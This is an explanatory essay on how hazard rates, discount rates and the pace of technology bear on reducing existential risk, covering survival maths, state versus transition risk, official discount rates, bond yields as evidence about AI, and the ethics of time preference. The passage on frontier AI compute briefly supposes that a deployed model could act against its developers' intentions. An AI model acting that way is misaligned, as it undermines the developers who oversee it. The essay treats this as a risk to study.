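# Discounting, the pace of technology and the timing of existential risk reduction

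## What do hazard rates, discounting and the pace of technology have to do with one another?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's future welfare. Governments, foundations and researchers who want to prevent one must decide how much money and research time to spend now on dangers that may lie decades ahead. The answer depends partly on how much weight they give to later benefits, and partly on how fast technology advances. New technologies create some dangers and remove others, and faster progress changes how long people live with a danger and how long they have to prepare for it.

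Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described two others in an interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse that damages the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader 2013 definition, which Goff quotes in *Scale and Existential Risk*, includes any "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. A civilization permanently stuck far below the technology it could have reached would therefore count, however long it lasted. Economists tend to use a narrower definition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines a catastrophe as an event that wipes out human welfare or comes close to doing so. Under that definition, permanent stagnation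 is not itself a catastrophe, though it can make one more likely.

### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate, written *h*, is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Take a hazard of 0.1% a year, a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern made familiar in 2007 and that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present day in a simulation. Over a century the yearly hazards add up to 0.1. The sum over all future time is the cumulative risk, and for any stretch of time the same formula gives the chance of getting through:

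probability of survival = *e*^(−sum of the hazards), with *e* ≈ 2.718

For the century this comes to 0.905, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because the hazard in year 80 matters only if humanity has survived the first 79. The gap widens as the hazard grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the example of a 1% hazard every month for a year, which adds up to 0.12 but gives about an 11% chance of a catastrophe.

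At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting another 10,000. Under any constant hazard above zero, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Indefinite survival is possible only if the hazard falls toward zero fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and halves every century, cumulative risk over all time is about 0.14, and the probability of survival is 87%. But if it falls in inverse proportion to elapsed time, so that it is ten times lower once ten times as many years have passed, each tenfold increase in elapsed time adds the same amount to cumulative risk, which grows without limit.

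Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out asteroids and supervolcanoes because the risk is so small, though nobody expects these hazards to stop. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the survival formula to estimate a ceiling on natural extinction risk from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural hazard had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. A less strict test, which rules out any rate that gives less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, puts the ceiling at 1 in 87,000 a year. The same test applied to the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century.

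People who study their own past will always find that they survived it, which could distort the figures. To test how much, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled the step from early humans to people able to date fossils. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the ceilings move by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few lineages that developed science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history. The distortion becomes severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, close to the full 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because signs of modern behavior appear in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they become widespread in Europe and western Asia.

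The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history, which excludes nuclear war. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in the year of the crisis was more than four times their most cautious ceiling. The one in a thousand is an assumption, and there is no track record from which to estimate the true figure. Still, a hazard like Stern's is 870 times as high as 1 in 870,000, which is why the debate about timing is almost entirely about risks that people create.

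Ord dates the change to the atomic bomb, when the risks humanity posed to itself first rose above the natural background. He believes the present is the most dangerous period humanity will ever go through. Other writers call such a period a time of perils, a limited span of high existential risk followed by lasting low risk if humanity survives it. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on whether this hypothesis is right. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and removing all risk from the coming century would add only 100. If the hazard instead drops to one in a million a year after the century, removing the century's risk adds about 95,000 years, because it eliminates a 9.5% chance of losing a future that averages a million years. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that advocates of the hypothesis mostly assert it without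 a strong defense. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this is true of earlier writers, and they defend the hypothesis with a growth model in which richer societies buy more safety.

### Benefits that come late

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which economists reduce a future benefit or cost to find its present value, meaning its value today. Suppose a program would prevent $1 billion of damage 100 years from now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the present value of that benefit is $1 billion divided by 1.03^100, or about $52 million, so by this calculation nobody should pay more than that for the program now. The rate usually reflects both impatience and the expectation that later generations will be richer. Philosophers dispute whether impatience should count at all in decisions about other people's lives.

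A constant hazard has the same mathematical form as discounting, because each year of waiting cuts the chance that anyone will be around to enjoy a benefit by a fixed fraction, just as discounting cuts the benefit's value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore use a single rate for both pure time preference (giving welfare less weight only because it comes later) and natural, unavoidable extinction risk. They keep the human-made hazard separate because people can spend money to lower it.

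The pace of technology affects the same calculation by changing when the damage would occur. If faster progress meant that the $1 billion of damage threatened in 50 years instead of 100, the present value of preventing it would rise from $52 million to about $228 million, even with the same size of danger and the same discount rate. Anyone who discounts the future therefore has a reason to care when dangerous technologies will arrive, whether or not arriving earlier makes them more dangerous.

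### State risk and transition risk

Whether it does make them more dangerous depends on how the risk comes about. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. As long as the world cannot deflect asteroids, each year adds to the chance that a large one will hit. Nuclear arsenals are a human-made example, since a crisis could set them off in any year that they stand ready. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology, and the years spent beforehand do not add to it. Bostrom set out the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling transition risk "step risk", though the EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* cites slightly earlier mentions.

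Faster technological progress reduces the total state risk but doesn't change the risk from a one-off step. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology levels that each carry a state risk of 0.1% a year. The chance of a catastrophe on the way is 9.5% if the passage takes 100 years and about 4.9% if it takes 50. But a one-off experiment with a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe carries the same risk whether scientists run it next year or in 2090. The economist Charles Jones has modeled technological development in this way and compares it to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger sooner does not load more bullets.

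The 5% risk can change during the wait. Researchers who spend that time making the experiment safer will lower it, and a more reckless political climate by 2090 may raise it. This is why the EA Forum entry finds a general case for ending state risks quickly, but no general case for either haste or delay with transition risks.

AI developers may face both state risks and step risks at once. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) assigns a state risk to every level of AI capability, because a model in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions or to serve someone who misuses it. Training a stronger model carries a step risk, which in Gan's framework does not depend directly on how fast the frontier moves. A laboratory that slows down takes the same steps and spends more months exposed to the state risk at each level, but it also reaches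 each level with more safety knowledge, which lowers both kinds of risk. Whether slowing down helps on balance depends on the size of these effects.

The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks, human-made risks are mostly transition risks, and human-made risks are much larger. The claim that human-made risks are mostly transition risks is doubtful, since nuclear weapons and a widespread ability to engineer pathogens both pose state risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, Bostrom similarly judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, and this is a large part of why he regards fast progress in computer hardware as undesirable. Someone who thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is high has reason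 to disagree.

### Changing the pace

Acceleration means going through the same sequence of technology levels in less calendar time, and delay means reaching those levels later. Under permanent stagnation, the world stays at one level. Selective acceleration brings forward only some technologies, such as vaccines but not the tools for engineering pathogens. Bostrom calls advancing protective technologies relative to dangerous ones "differential technological development".

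Suppose that a century of technological change lies ahead with a state risk of 0.1% a year, that the 5% experiment comes at the end of it, and that the world is safe afterward. The chance of a catastrophe then depends on the path:

| Path | State risk | Risk from the experiment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace, 100 years | 9.5% | 5% | 14.0% |
| Acceleration, 50 years | 4.9% | 5% | 9.6% |
| Delay, 150 years | 13.9% | 5% | 18.2% |
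| Permanent stagnation before the experiment | approaches 100% | none | approaches 100% |
| Selective acceleration that halves both dangers, 100 years | 4.9% | 2.5% | 7.3% |

Stagnation avoids the risk of running the experiment, but state risk keeps accumulating and matches the avoided risk after about 51 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a thought experiment in which some shock returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might well be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. Stagnation is safe only if the level at which the world stops carries no risk. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize earlier studies for assuming that it carries none.

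The figures for acceleration also depend on assumptions. One is that the world becomes safe once it has passed through the dangerous range of technology. If each later range is just as dangerous, moving faster only brings the next danger forward. Another is that the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Some protection may come from institutions, treaties or habits that don't develop faster when technology does, and a world that moved through dangerous technologies twice as fast would have less of that protection when it reached each one.

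This second assumption is hardest to defend in a time compression, when decades of technological change happen within a few years. If the century in the table took five years, state risk would shrink to 0.5% and the total to 5.5%, by far the best result from a change of speed alone. But the average hazard per year would be more than seven times as high as at the usual pace, because the experiment would fall within five years instead of a hundred. People living through it could see danger rise steeply while the chance of eventual survival improved. They would also have only five years to do whatever preparation the figures assume.

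Some scenarios for advanced AI are faster than that. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes 18 months between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. Half of the capability gain comes in roughly the last three months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard does too. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as scenario inputs, not as estimates. A protective measure's lead time is the calendar time from its start until it works. A measure with a two-year lead time, started on the first day of those 18 months, would be ready six months after they ended.

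## What is a discount rate made of, and what does it do to distant catastrophes?

Economists who build a discount rate from its parts usually start from the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η*g*

Here ρ is pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−η) to someone who consumes *c*. Doubling a person's consumption then halves the value of an extra dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

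Consumption that grows at rate *g* is *e*^(*gt*) times as large after *t* years, so an extra dollar is then worth *e*^(−η*gt*) times what it is worth today. Pure time preference multiplies this by *e*^(−ρ*t*). The product is *e*^(−(ρ+η*g*)*t*), which gives the rule's yearly discount rate of ρ + η*g*. With ρ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 2.5%. Four-fifths of that comes from the expectation that the people who get the money later will need it less, rather than from impatience.

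This reasoning applies to money and the goods it buys, but not to lives or welfare, because the η*g* term converts money into welfare, and a benefit already expressed in welfare needs no conversion. A woman who would die in an epidemic in 2126 loses no less because her neighbors are rich. The UK Treasury accepted this for health in 2018, when its Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending, set a rate of 1.5% for health and kept 3.5% for most other things. The health rate is two points lower because it leaves out η*g*. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) prefer to convert health into money and then discount it at the ordinary rate. If people's willingness to pay for health rises by 2% a year, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

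Getting this wrong has large effects over long periods, because the rate compounds. This is what remains of a future benefit at four constant rates:

| Yearly rate | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% | 37% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 23% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 7% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.00000015% |

Someone who applied the 7% rate to lives would count the deaths of eight billion people in 300 years as about 12 deaths today.

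### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these parameters followed Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Stern set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1 and expected growth of about 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the leading models of the climate and the economy, objected that people demand much higher returns on their investments. He set ρ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives a rate of 5.5% with growth of 2%. Damage of $1 billion in 100 years has a present value of $249 million at Stern's rate and $4.7 million, about one-fiftieth of that, at Nordhaus's.

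About two-thirds of the gap between the two rates comes from η*g*, which is 1.3 points for Stern and 4 points for Nordhaus. That term does not apply to lives. Discounted at ρ alone, a life in 100 years keeps 90% of its weight under Stern's figure and 23% under Nordhaus's, a fourfold difference, compared with fiftyfold for money. The remaining question is moral: whether ρ should be above zero at all. Stern thought it should be only to account for the extinction hazard already mentioned, which makes up his entire 0.1%, and he added nothing for impatience.

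The Ramsey rule is also limited because it gives the value of one more dollar to people on a given path of growth, and an existential catastrophe would end that path. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to stop using a standard rate for effects more than 125 years away and for projects big enough to change the economy's growth, and instead to estimate the effects on welfare directly. For irreversible losses, among which they include extinction, they recommend methods that put a value on keeping options open.

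### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for the distant future

Nobody knows which discount rate will turn out to be right over a century or more. In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that under this uncertainty we should average the present values that the candidate rates produce, rather than the rates themselves.

Suppose the true discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Then $1 billion in 100 years is worth $370 million today if the rate is 1% and a little over $1 million if it is 7%, for an average of $185 million. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same result, whereas the average rate of 4% would give only $20 million. Over 300 years the equivalent rate is 1.2%, and it keeps falling toward 1% over longer periods because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average after the first century.

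In 2004 the French economist Christian Gollier found that the same uncertainty seemed to justify the opposite conclusion if one compared values at the end of the period instead of today. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $868 at 7%. The average is $435, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%, and over longer periods the equivalent rate *rises* toward 7%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict together in 2010. If investments return 7% for a century, people end up very rich, and an extra dollar is worth little to them. Once the calculation includes this, both methods give a rate that falls toward the lowest possible one.

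The argument works only if the uncertainty lasts. If growth is high in one decade and low in the next, the differences largely cancel and the rate hardly declines. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to matter much. They found a marked decline only when they allowed for the possibility that the economy settles into a different long-run growth rate, and even then the risk-free rate fell by just 0.75 percentage points over 100 years. Weitzman's logic is still sound, but a spread as wide as 1% to 7% exaggerates its practical effect.

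### What experts recommend

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts, most of them economists who had published on discounting. It asked them separately about ρ, η, future growth and the real risk-free interest rate, and about the discount rate they would recommend for long-term public projects. The mean recommendation was 2.27% and the median 2%, with answers from 0% to 10%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable.

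The respondents agreed much less about the components of the rate. For ρ, the median answer was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, the most common was zero and the highest was 8%. Most respondents also did not derive their recommended rate from the Ramsey rule. Putting the mean answers for ρ, η and growth into that formula gives about 3.4%, more than a percentage point above the mean rate they recommended. The consensus on 2% is therefore useful to a government choosing a rate for railways, but much less useful for deciding how heavily to discount future lives, because ρ is the component that matters there.

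Freeman and Groom ran a newer survey in early 2026, open to anyone but aimed mainly at academics. Most respondents wanted the UK to keep basing its discount rate on social welfare rather than market returns, and they strongly favored rates that decline over time. Many expected consumption growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, which suggests that few were expecting an AI boom.

### Official rates in late 2026

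The UK cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in the budget of October 2026. The old rate was the sum of 0.5% for ρ, 2% for growth with η at 1, and 1% for "catastrophic risk", a mixture of existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete. For the new rate, Freeman and Groom kept ρ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and lowered growth to 1.5%, which gives 2.375%. They subtracted half a point because the possibility of economic disasters gives society a reason to save, then rounded the resulting 1.875% up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence. The remaining 1% is a risk premium, included because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least.

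Some projects do the reverse. For projects such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism measures against the largest attacks, Freeman and Groom propose a premium of minus 0.5% and a total rate of 1.5%. This would more than quadruple the present value of a benefit a century away, compared with the standard schedule. The argument works for disasters with survivors, since a stockpile of vaccines is worth most to people whom a pandemic has made poor. It does not apply as neatly to extinction, which leaves nobody to value an extra dollar, so the benefit of preventing extinction has to be counted in lives and welfare. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

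US federal agencies follow Circular A-4 when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the 2003 version, they were to report results at both 3%, the average real yield on long-term government bonds over the previous 30 years, and 7%, an estimate of the return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023 and added lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and bring back the old one. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms that the 2023 text is no longer in force. Freeman and Groom point out that, as a result, bond yields from the 1970s now help set the American rate, while no yield after 2003 affects it.

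| Guidance | Yearly rate | Present value of 1 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version (in force) | 3% and 7% | 52 million and 1.2 million |
| US, 2023 version (revoked) | 2%, later lower | over 138 million |
| UK, before October 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 51 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | 78 million |
| Freeman and Groom, disaster protection | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 339 million |

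### What very fast growth would do

All these rates are based on growth continuing at about its historical pace. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the discount rate would rise from 2.5% to 10.5%, with ρ at 0.5% and η at 1. The present value of preventing a $1 billion loss in 50 years would then fall from $291 million to about $7 million. By that time, people would be more than 100 times as rich as they are now and would barely notice the loss.

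If a disaster instead destroys 1% of consumption, the loss grows with the economy at rate *g*, and the discount rate applied to 1% of today's consumption is ρ + (η − 1)*g*. With η at 1, this is ρ, however fast the economy grows. With η at 2, it is ρ + *g*, so fast growth still makes distant losses count for much less, because even a large sum adds little to the welfare of people who are already so rich. Where the benefit is measured in lives, the η*g* term does not apply, whatever the growth rate. An AI boom would therefore weaken the case for protecting a fixed amount of future wealth far more than the case for protecting future people.

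### Interest rates as evidence about AI

The Ramsey rule can also be used to infer people's expectations from interest rates. In a simple model of the economy, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) settles at ρ + η*g*, plus savers' yearly chance of dying. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this to ask whether financial markets expect transformative AI, meaning AI that either speeds up growth enormously or threatens human survival. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead, and those who expect to be rich also have more reason to borrow. Either expectation should therefore make lenders scarce and raise real interest rates.

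A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, spread evenly, would add about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly rate on a 30-year bond. A 50% chance that consumption in 30 years will be ten times what it would otherwise be would add about 2 points if η is 1. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Halperin and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

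More recent figures look similar. Freeman and Groom report that the real yield on 30-year British government bonds was 2.2% in June 2026. With ordinary growth of 1.5%, their parameters give a rate between 1.9% and 2.4%, which leaves little room for two extra percentage points. But this comparison depends on the simple model being right about the direction of the effect, and work from 2025 and 2026 has made that doubtful.

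Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with what randomly shuffled release dates would produce, and dropped up to three releases at a time to check that a few releases did not account for the pattern.

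If the simple model fully explains the change in yields, the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. That is hard to believe, because if the effects of 30 releases lasted and added up, expected growth would have dropped by about 1.5 points, equal to all the growth Freeman and Groom expect for Britain. Either much of the effect fades after the six weeks, or something else is moving yields.

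Maresca (2025), an economist at New York University, first found that the prospect of transformative AI should raise interest rates well before it arrives, because households compete to own wealth when it does. In Maresca's later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The gains go to owners of risky assets. Households that depend on safe bonds may expect to be worse off, so they save more, which lowers yields. Another possible explanation for lower yields, given in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post on joint work with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, is that growth from AI would make the public debt easier to repay, so investors accept a lower yield on it.

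Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. If investors cared only about how fast AI was advancing, yields should move in the same direction around both kinds of release. The difference suggests that investors also care about who will collect the profits, though it could have other causes.

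Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different kind of objection. Economic growth brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, and people who expect treatments or pleasures that money cannot yet buy have a reason to save for them, even if they also expect to be richer. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against transformative AI than they seemed in 2023. Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that investors are paying attention to AI, but do not show whether they expect it to go well.

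If fear of extinction ever did push up bond yields, it would also raise the discount rates of governments that base them on those yields. An extra 2.3 percentage points would turn a rate of 3% into 5.3% and cut the present value of a benefit 100 years away by about nine-tenths. A program to prevent extinction would then look less worthwhile because investors thought extinction more likely, even if the program could remove most of the danger they feared.

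## Should a harm count for less because it happens later?

Growing wealth gives no reason to discount lives, so counting a death for less because it happens later requires a positive rate of pure time preference, ρ. Most moral philosophers who have written about this think ρ should be zero, which was also the most common answer in Drupp and colleagues' survey of economists.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued that from an impartial point of view, when people live does not affect how much their happiness is worth. Frank Ramsey agreed. In the 1928 paper that introduced the Ramsey rule, he called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Critics of utilitarianism often accept this part of it. John Rawls saw no grounds for pure time preference, and the political philosopher Simon Caney argues that being born later does not make people less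 deserving or their needs less pressing.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the most influential modern case against counting later harms for less. His 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives the example of a nuclear waste leak that kills someone. The victim loses as much whether the leak happens in 10 years or in 500. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen made the same point by looking back in time. They asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra dessert.

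Even a low rate has extreme effects over such periods. If ρ is 1% a year, one death today outweighs 144 deaths 500 years from now and almost 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now. An adviser to Cleopatra who used that rate would have preferred 700 million deaths in our time to one death in hers.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with time itself

Parfit and Cowen accept that we often have good reasons to give later effects less weight. They argue that we should apply each reason separately, because none grows by a fixed percentage every year.

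One reason given for counting later harms less is uncertainty. A harm with a 10% chance of happening should count for a tenth as much as the same harm would if it were certain, whatever its date. Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, but some harms become more likely with time, such as a leak from a corroding waste container. If we have already multiplied a harm by its probability, discounting it at rate ρ because the future is uncertain counts the same uncertainty twice.

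Growing wealth is another reason to discount, and the η*g* term of the Ramsey rule already covers it. If we expected later generations to be poorer, the same term would make an extra dollar count for more later than it does now.

The third is opportunity cost. At a real return of 3%, $1 million invested today becomes $19 million in 100 years, so it could pay for $19 million of damage then. But this argument holds only if somebody sets the money aside and money can make up for the loss. Parfit gives the example of an airport that would destroy beautiful countryside. Nobody can invest the pleasure of next year's walks at 3%, so opportunity cost gives no reason to value those walks more than walks in a century. The same goes for lives. If investing the money would let us save more people later, that is a reason to wait, and we can account for it while giving every life equal weight.

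### Deference to markets and voters

Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, describe two dominant approaches to setting discount rates, one based on market prices and the other on the ethics of distributing welfare over time. William Nordhaus, who preferred the first, complained that Nicholas Stern's near-zero ρ came from the "British utilitarian tradition". On the market-based view, people's saving and borrowing show that they are impatient, and governments should not replace people's preferences with those of philosophers.

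However, saving and borrowing mostly show how people spread their own money over their own lives. A Marginal Revolution post, *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), illustrates why this matters with a basketball fan who wants the New York Knicks to win a title in 2022 rather than 2030. Someone who thinks satisfying preferences is good should give this preference some weight, even if it has no further justification. But when a policy helps one generation and harms another, different people gain and lose, so one person's impatience cannot justify the policy.

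The evidence is mixed on whether people who are impatient in their own affairs also discount the future more in public policy. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites one survey in which more impatient people discounted the future *less* in public policy, and another that found no correlation. But Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, found that people who discounted money heavily also discounted lives heavily.

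Governments could instead ask citizens directly how much weight future people should get. Parfit replied that whether a government should obey its voters is a separate question from whether the voters are right. Voters deciding how much future people matter cannot find the answer in their own votes, and future people, who have the most at stake, cannot vote yet.

### How much the present would have to sacrifice

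If every future year counts as much as this one, a small benefit that lasts long enough outweighs any finite sacrifice today. One unit of welfare a year forever would justify any finite sacrifice if ρ is zero, but a sacrifice of only about 100 units if ρ is 1%. The economist Tjalling Koopmans warned in the 1960s that weighting all years equally could therefore require too much sacrifice from early generations. Each later generation would have the same reason to cut back, so the benefits might never reach anyone.

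The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference, society should save at least two-thirds of its income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". A simple growth model gives the same figure. Suppose all income comes from capital with a constant return *r*. If the rate of pure time preference, ρ, is zero, the Ramsey rule implies that consumption should grow at *r*/η a year. Capital has to grow at the same rate, which requires saving a fraction 1/η of income, or two-thirds if η is 1.5.

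The required saving depends heavily on η. If η is 3, it drops to one-third of income, because an extra dollar for richer descendants is then worth much less. Raising ρ alone does not solve the problem. With η at 1.5 and a return of 5%, Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% would still require saving 47% of income, far more than most countries save. Technological progress also lowers the required saving, since people who will be richer anyway need less help from us. The philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses a higher η and technological progress as alternatives to pure time preference in her 2017 survey of the debate.

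Parfit replied that if morality cannot demand unlimited sacrifice, we should say so directly and limit what any generation owes. Discounting is a bad substitute because it also excuses harms we could easily avoid. At a ρ of 1.5%, saving one life today would justify a waste site that kills 1,700 people in 500 years. A limit on sacrifice would not justify this if we could store the waste safely with little sacrifice. Parfit's reply leaves open where the limit should be. David Thorstad suggests in *High risk, low reward* that a persistently high risk of extinction would also reduce the need for pure time preference, because it makes the expected future much smaller.

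### Ranking futures that never end

Infinite futures also create a mathematical problem. Suppose welfare is 1 every year in one future and 2 every year in another. The second is clearly better, but both totals are infinite, so we cannot rank the futures by comparing totals. A good ranking should meet at least two conditions. Under the Pareto condition, a future is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. Under anonymity, swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference.

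In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking of infinite futures can satisfy both Pareto and anonymity and also be continuous. A ranking is continuous if a preference for one future over another stays the same under any small enough change to them. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without continuity, no formula can give every infinite future a numerical score that respects both Pareto and anonymity.

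Basu and Mitra's proof uses futures in which every generation has either a good life or a bad one. It constructs one future for each real number between 0 and 1, so that the future for a higher number has good lives in all the same generations as the future for a lower number, and in infinitely many more. Under the Pareto condition, turning one bad life in any of these futures into a good one must raise that future's score. But the new score must stay below the score of every future for a higher number, because anonymity lets us move the extra good life to a generation that has a good life in the higher-numbered future, and infinitely many other generations are still better off there. Each future therefore needs its own gap on the number line, between its old score and its new one, and none of the gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, but there are more real numbers between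 0 and 1 than fractions, so the gaps cannot all fit.

These theorems do not show that later generations matter less. If the future is finite, however long, simple addition satisfies both conditions. For infinite futures, we can compare running totals and prefer the future whose total eventually stays ahead. This also satisfies both conditions, but it cannot rank two futures whose totals keep overtaking each other. We can leave some such pairs unranked without discounting anyone.

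Discounting at any positive rate produces a finite score for every future with bounded welfare, by giving up anonymity. At a ρ of 0.0001% a year, a death in 500 years keeps 99.95% of its weight. The theorems therefore don't support a rate of 1%, or any other rate that would noticeably change policy.

### Partiality toward nearer generations

Caring more about some people than others does not require thinking that the others have a lower moral status. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Mogensen says that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but does not think that everybody should. Similarly, we might be allowed to favor our children over our grandchildren, and our grandchildren over more distant descendants. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". The δ in the title is another symbol for ρ, and the phrase comes from Stern, who thought this was the only ethical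 argument for pure time preference with any force.

Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this implausible. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, but far fewer would think so if the one were their own child.

Parfit also objected that partiality cannot justify a constant discount rate, and Mogensen agrees. Kinship gives our descendants extra weight beyond what we owe to everyone. That extra weight shrinks over the generations, but what we owe to everyone does not, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant rate of 1.5% a year would give someone living in 500 years 1/1,710 of our own weight, which is acceptable only if each of us may count for more than 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen considers this excessive and suggests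 that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

To see how much the minimum matters, suppose that the bonus halves every 25 years, or roughly once a generation:

| Years from now | Weight at a constant rate | Weight with a minimum of 1/500 | Yearly discount rate with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 2.7% |
| 250 | 1/1,024 | 1/336 | 0.9% |
| 500 | about 1/1,000,000 | 1/500 | 0.001% |

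Eight billion deaths in 500 years would count as fewer than 8,000 deaths today at the constant rate, but as 16 million with the minimum weight. This kind of partiality could strongly favor the next few generations, but a large enough far-future population would still outweigh the present. As Mogensen points out, such partiality therefore does not remove the worry about excessive sacrifice.

Kinship also seems to give us reason to favour only our own families. A Norwegian without relatives in Bangladesh has no such reason to prefer Bangladeshis alive today to those who will live in 2126. Mogensen responds that climate policy and the regulation of dangerous technologies are decisions for humanity as a whole, and that all future people will be humanity's descendants. He compares this to two mothers who can rescue two of three drowning children only by working together. Each mother has one child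 in the water, and the third child is a stranger to both. Neither has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their own two. Mogensen admits that it is unclear whether humanity can have loyalties as two mothers can.

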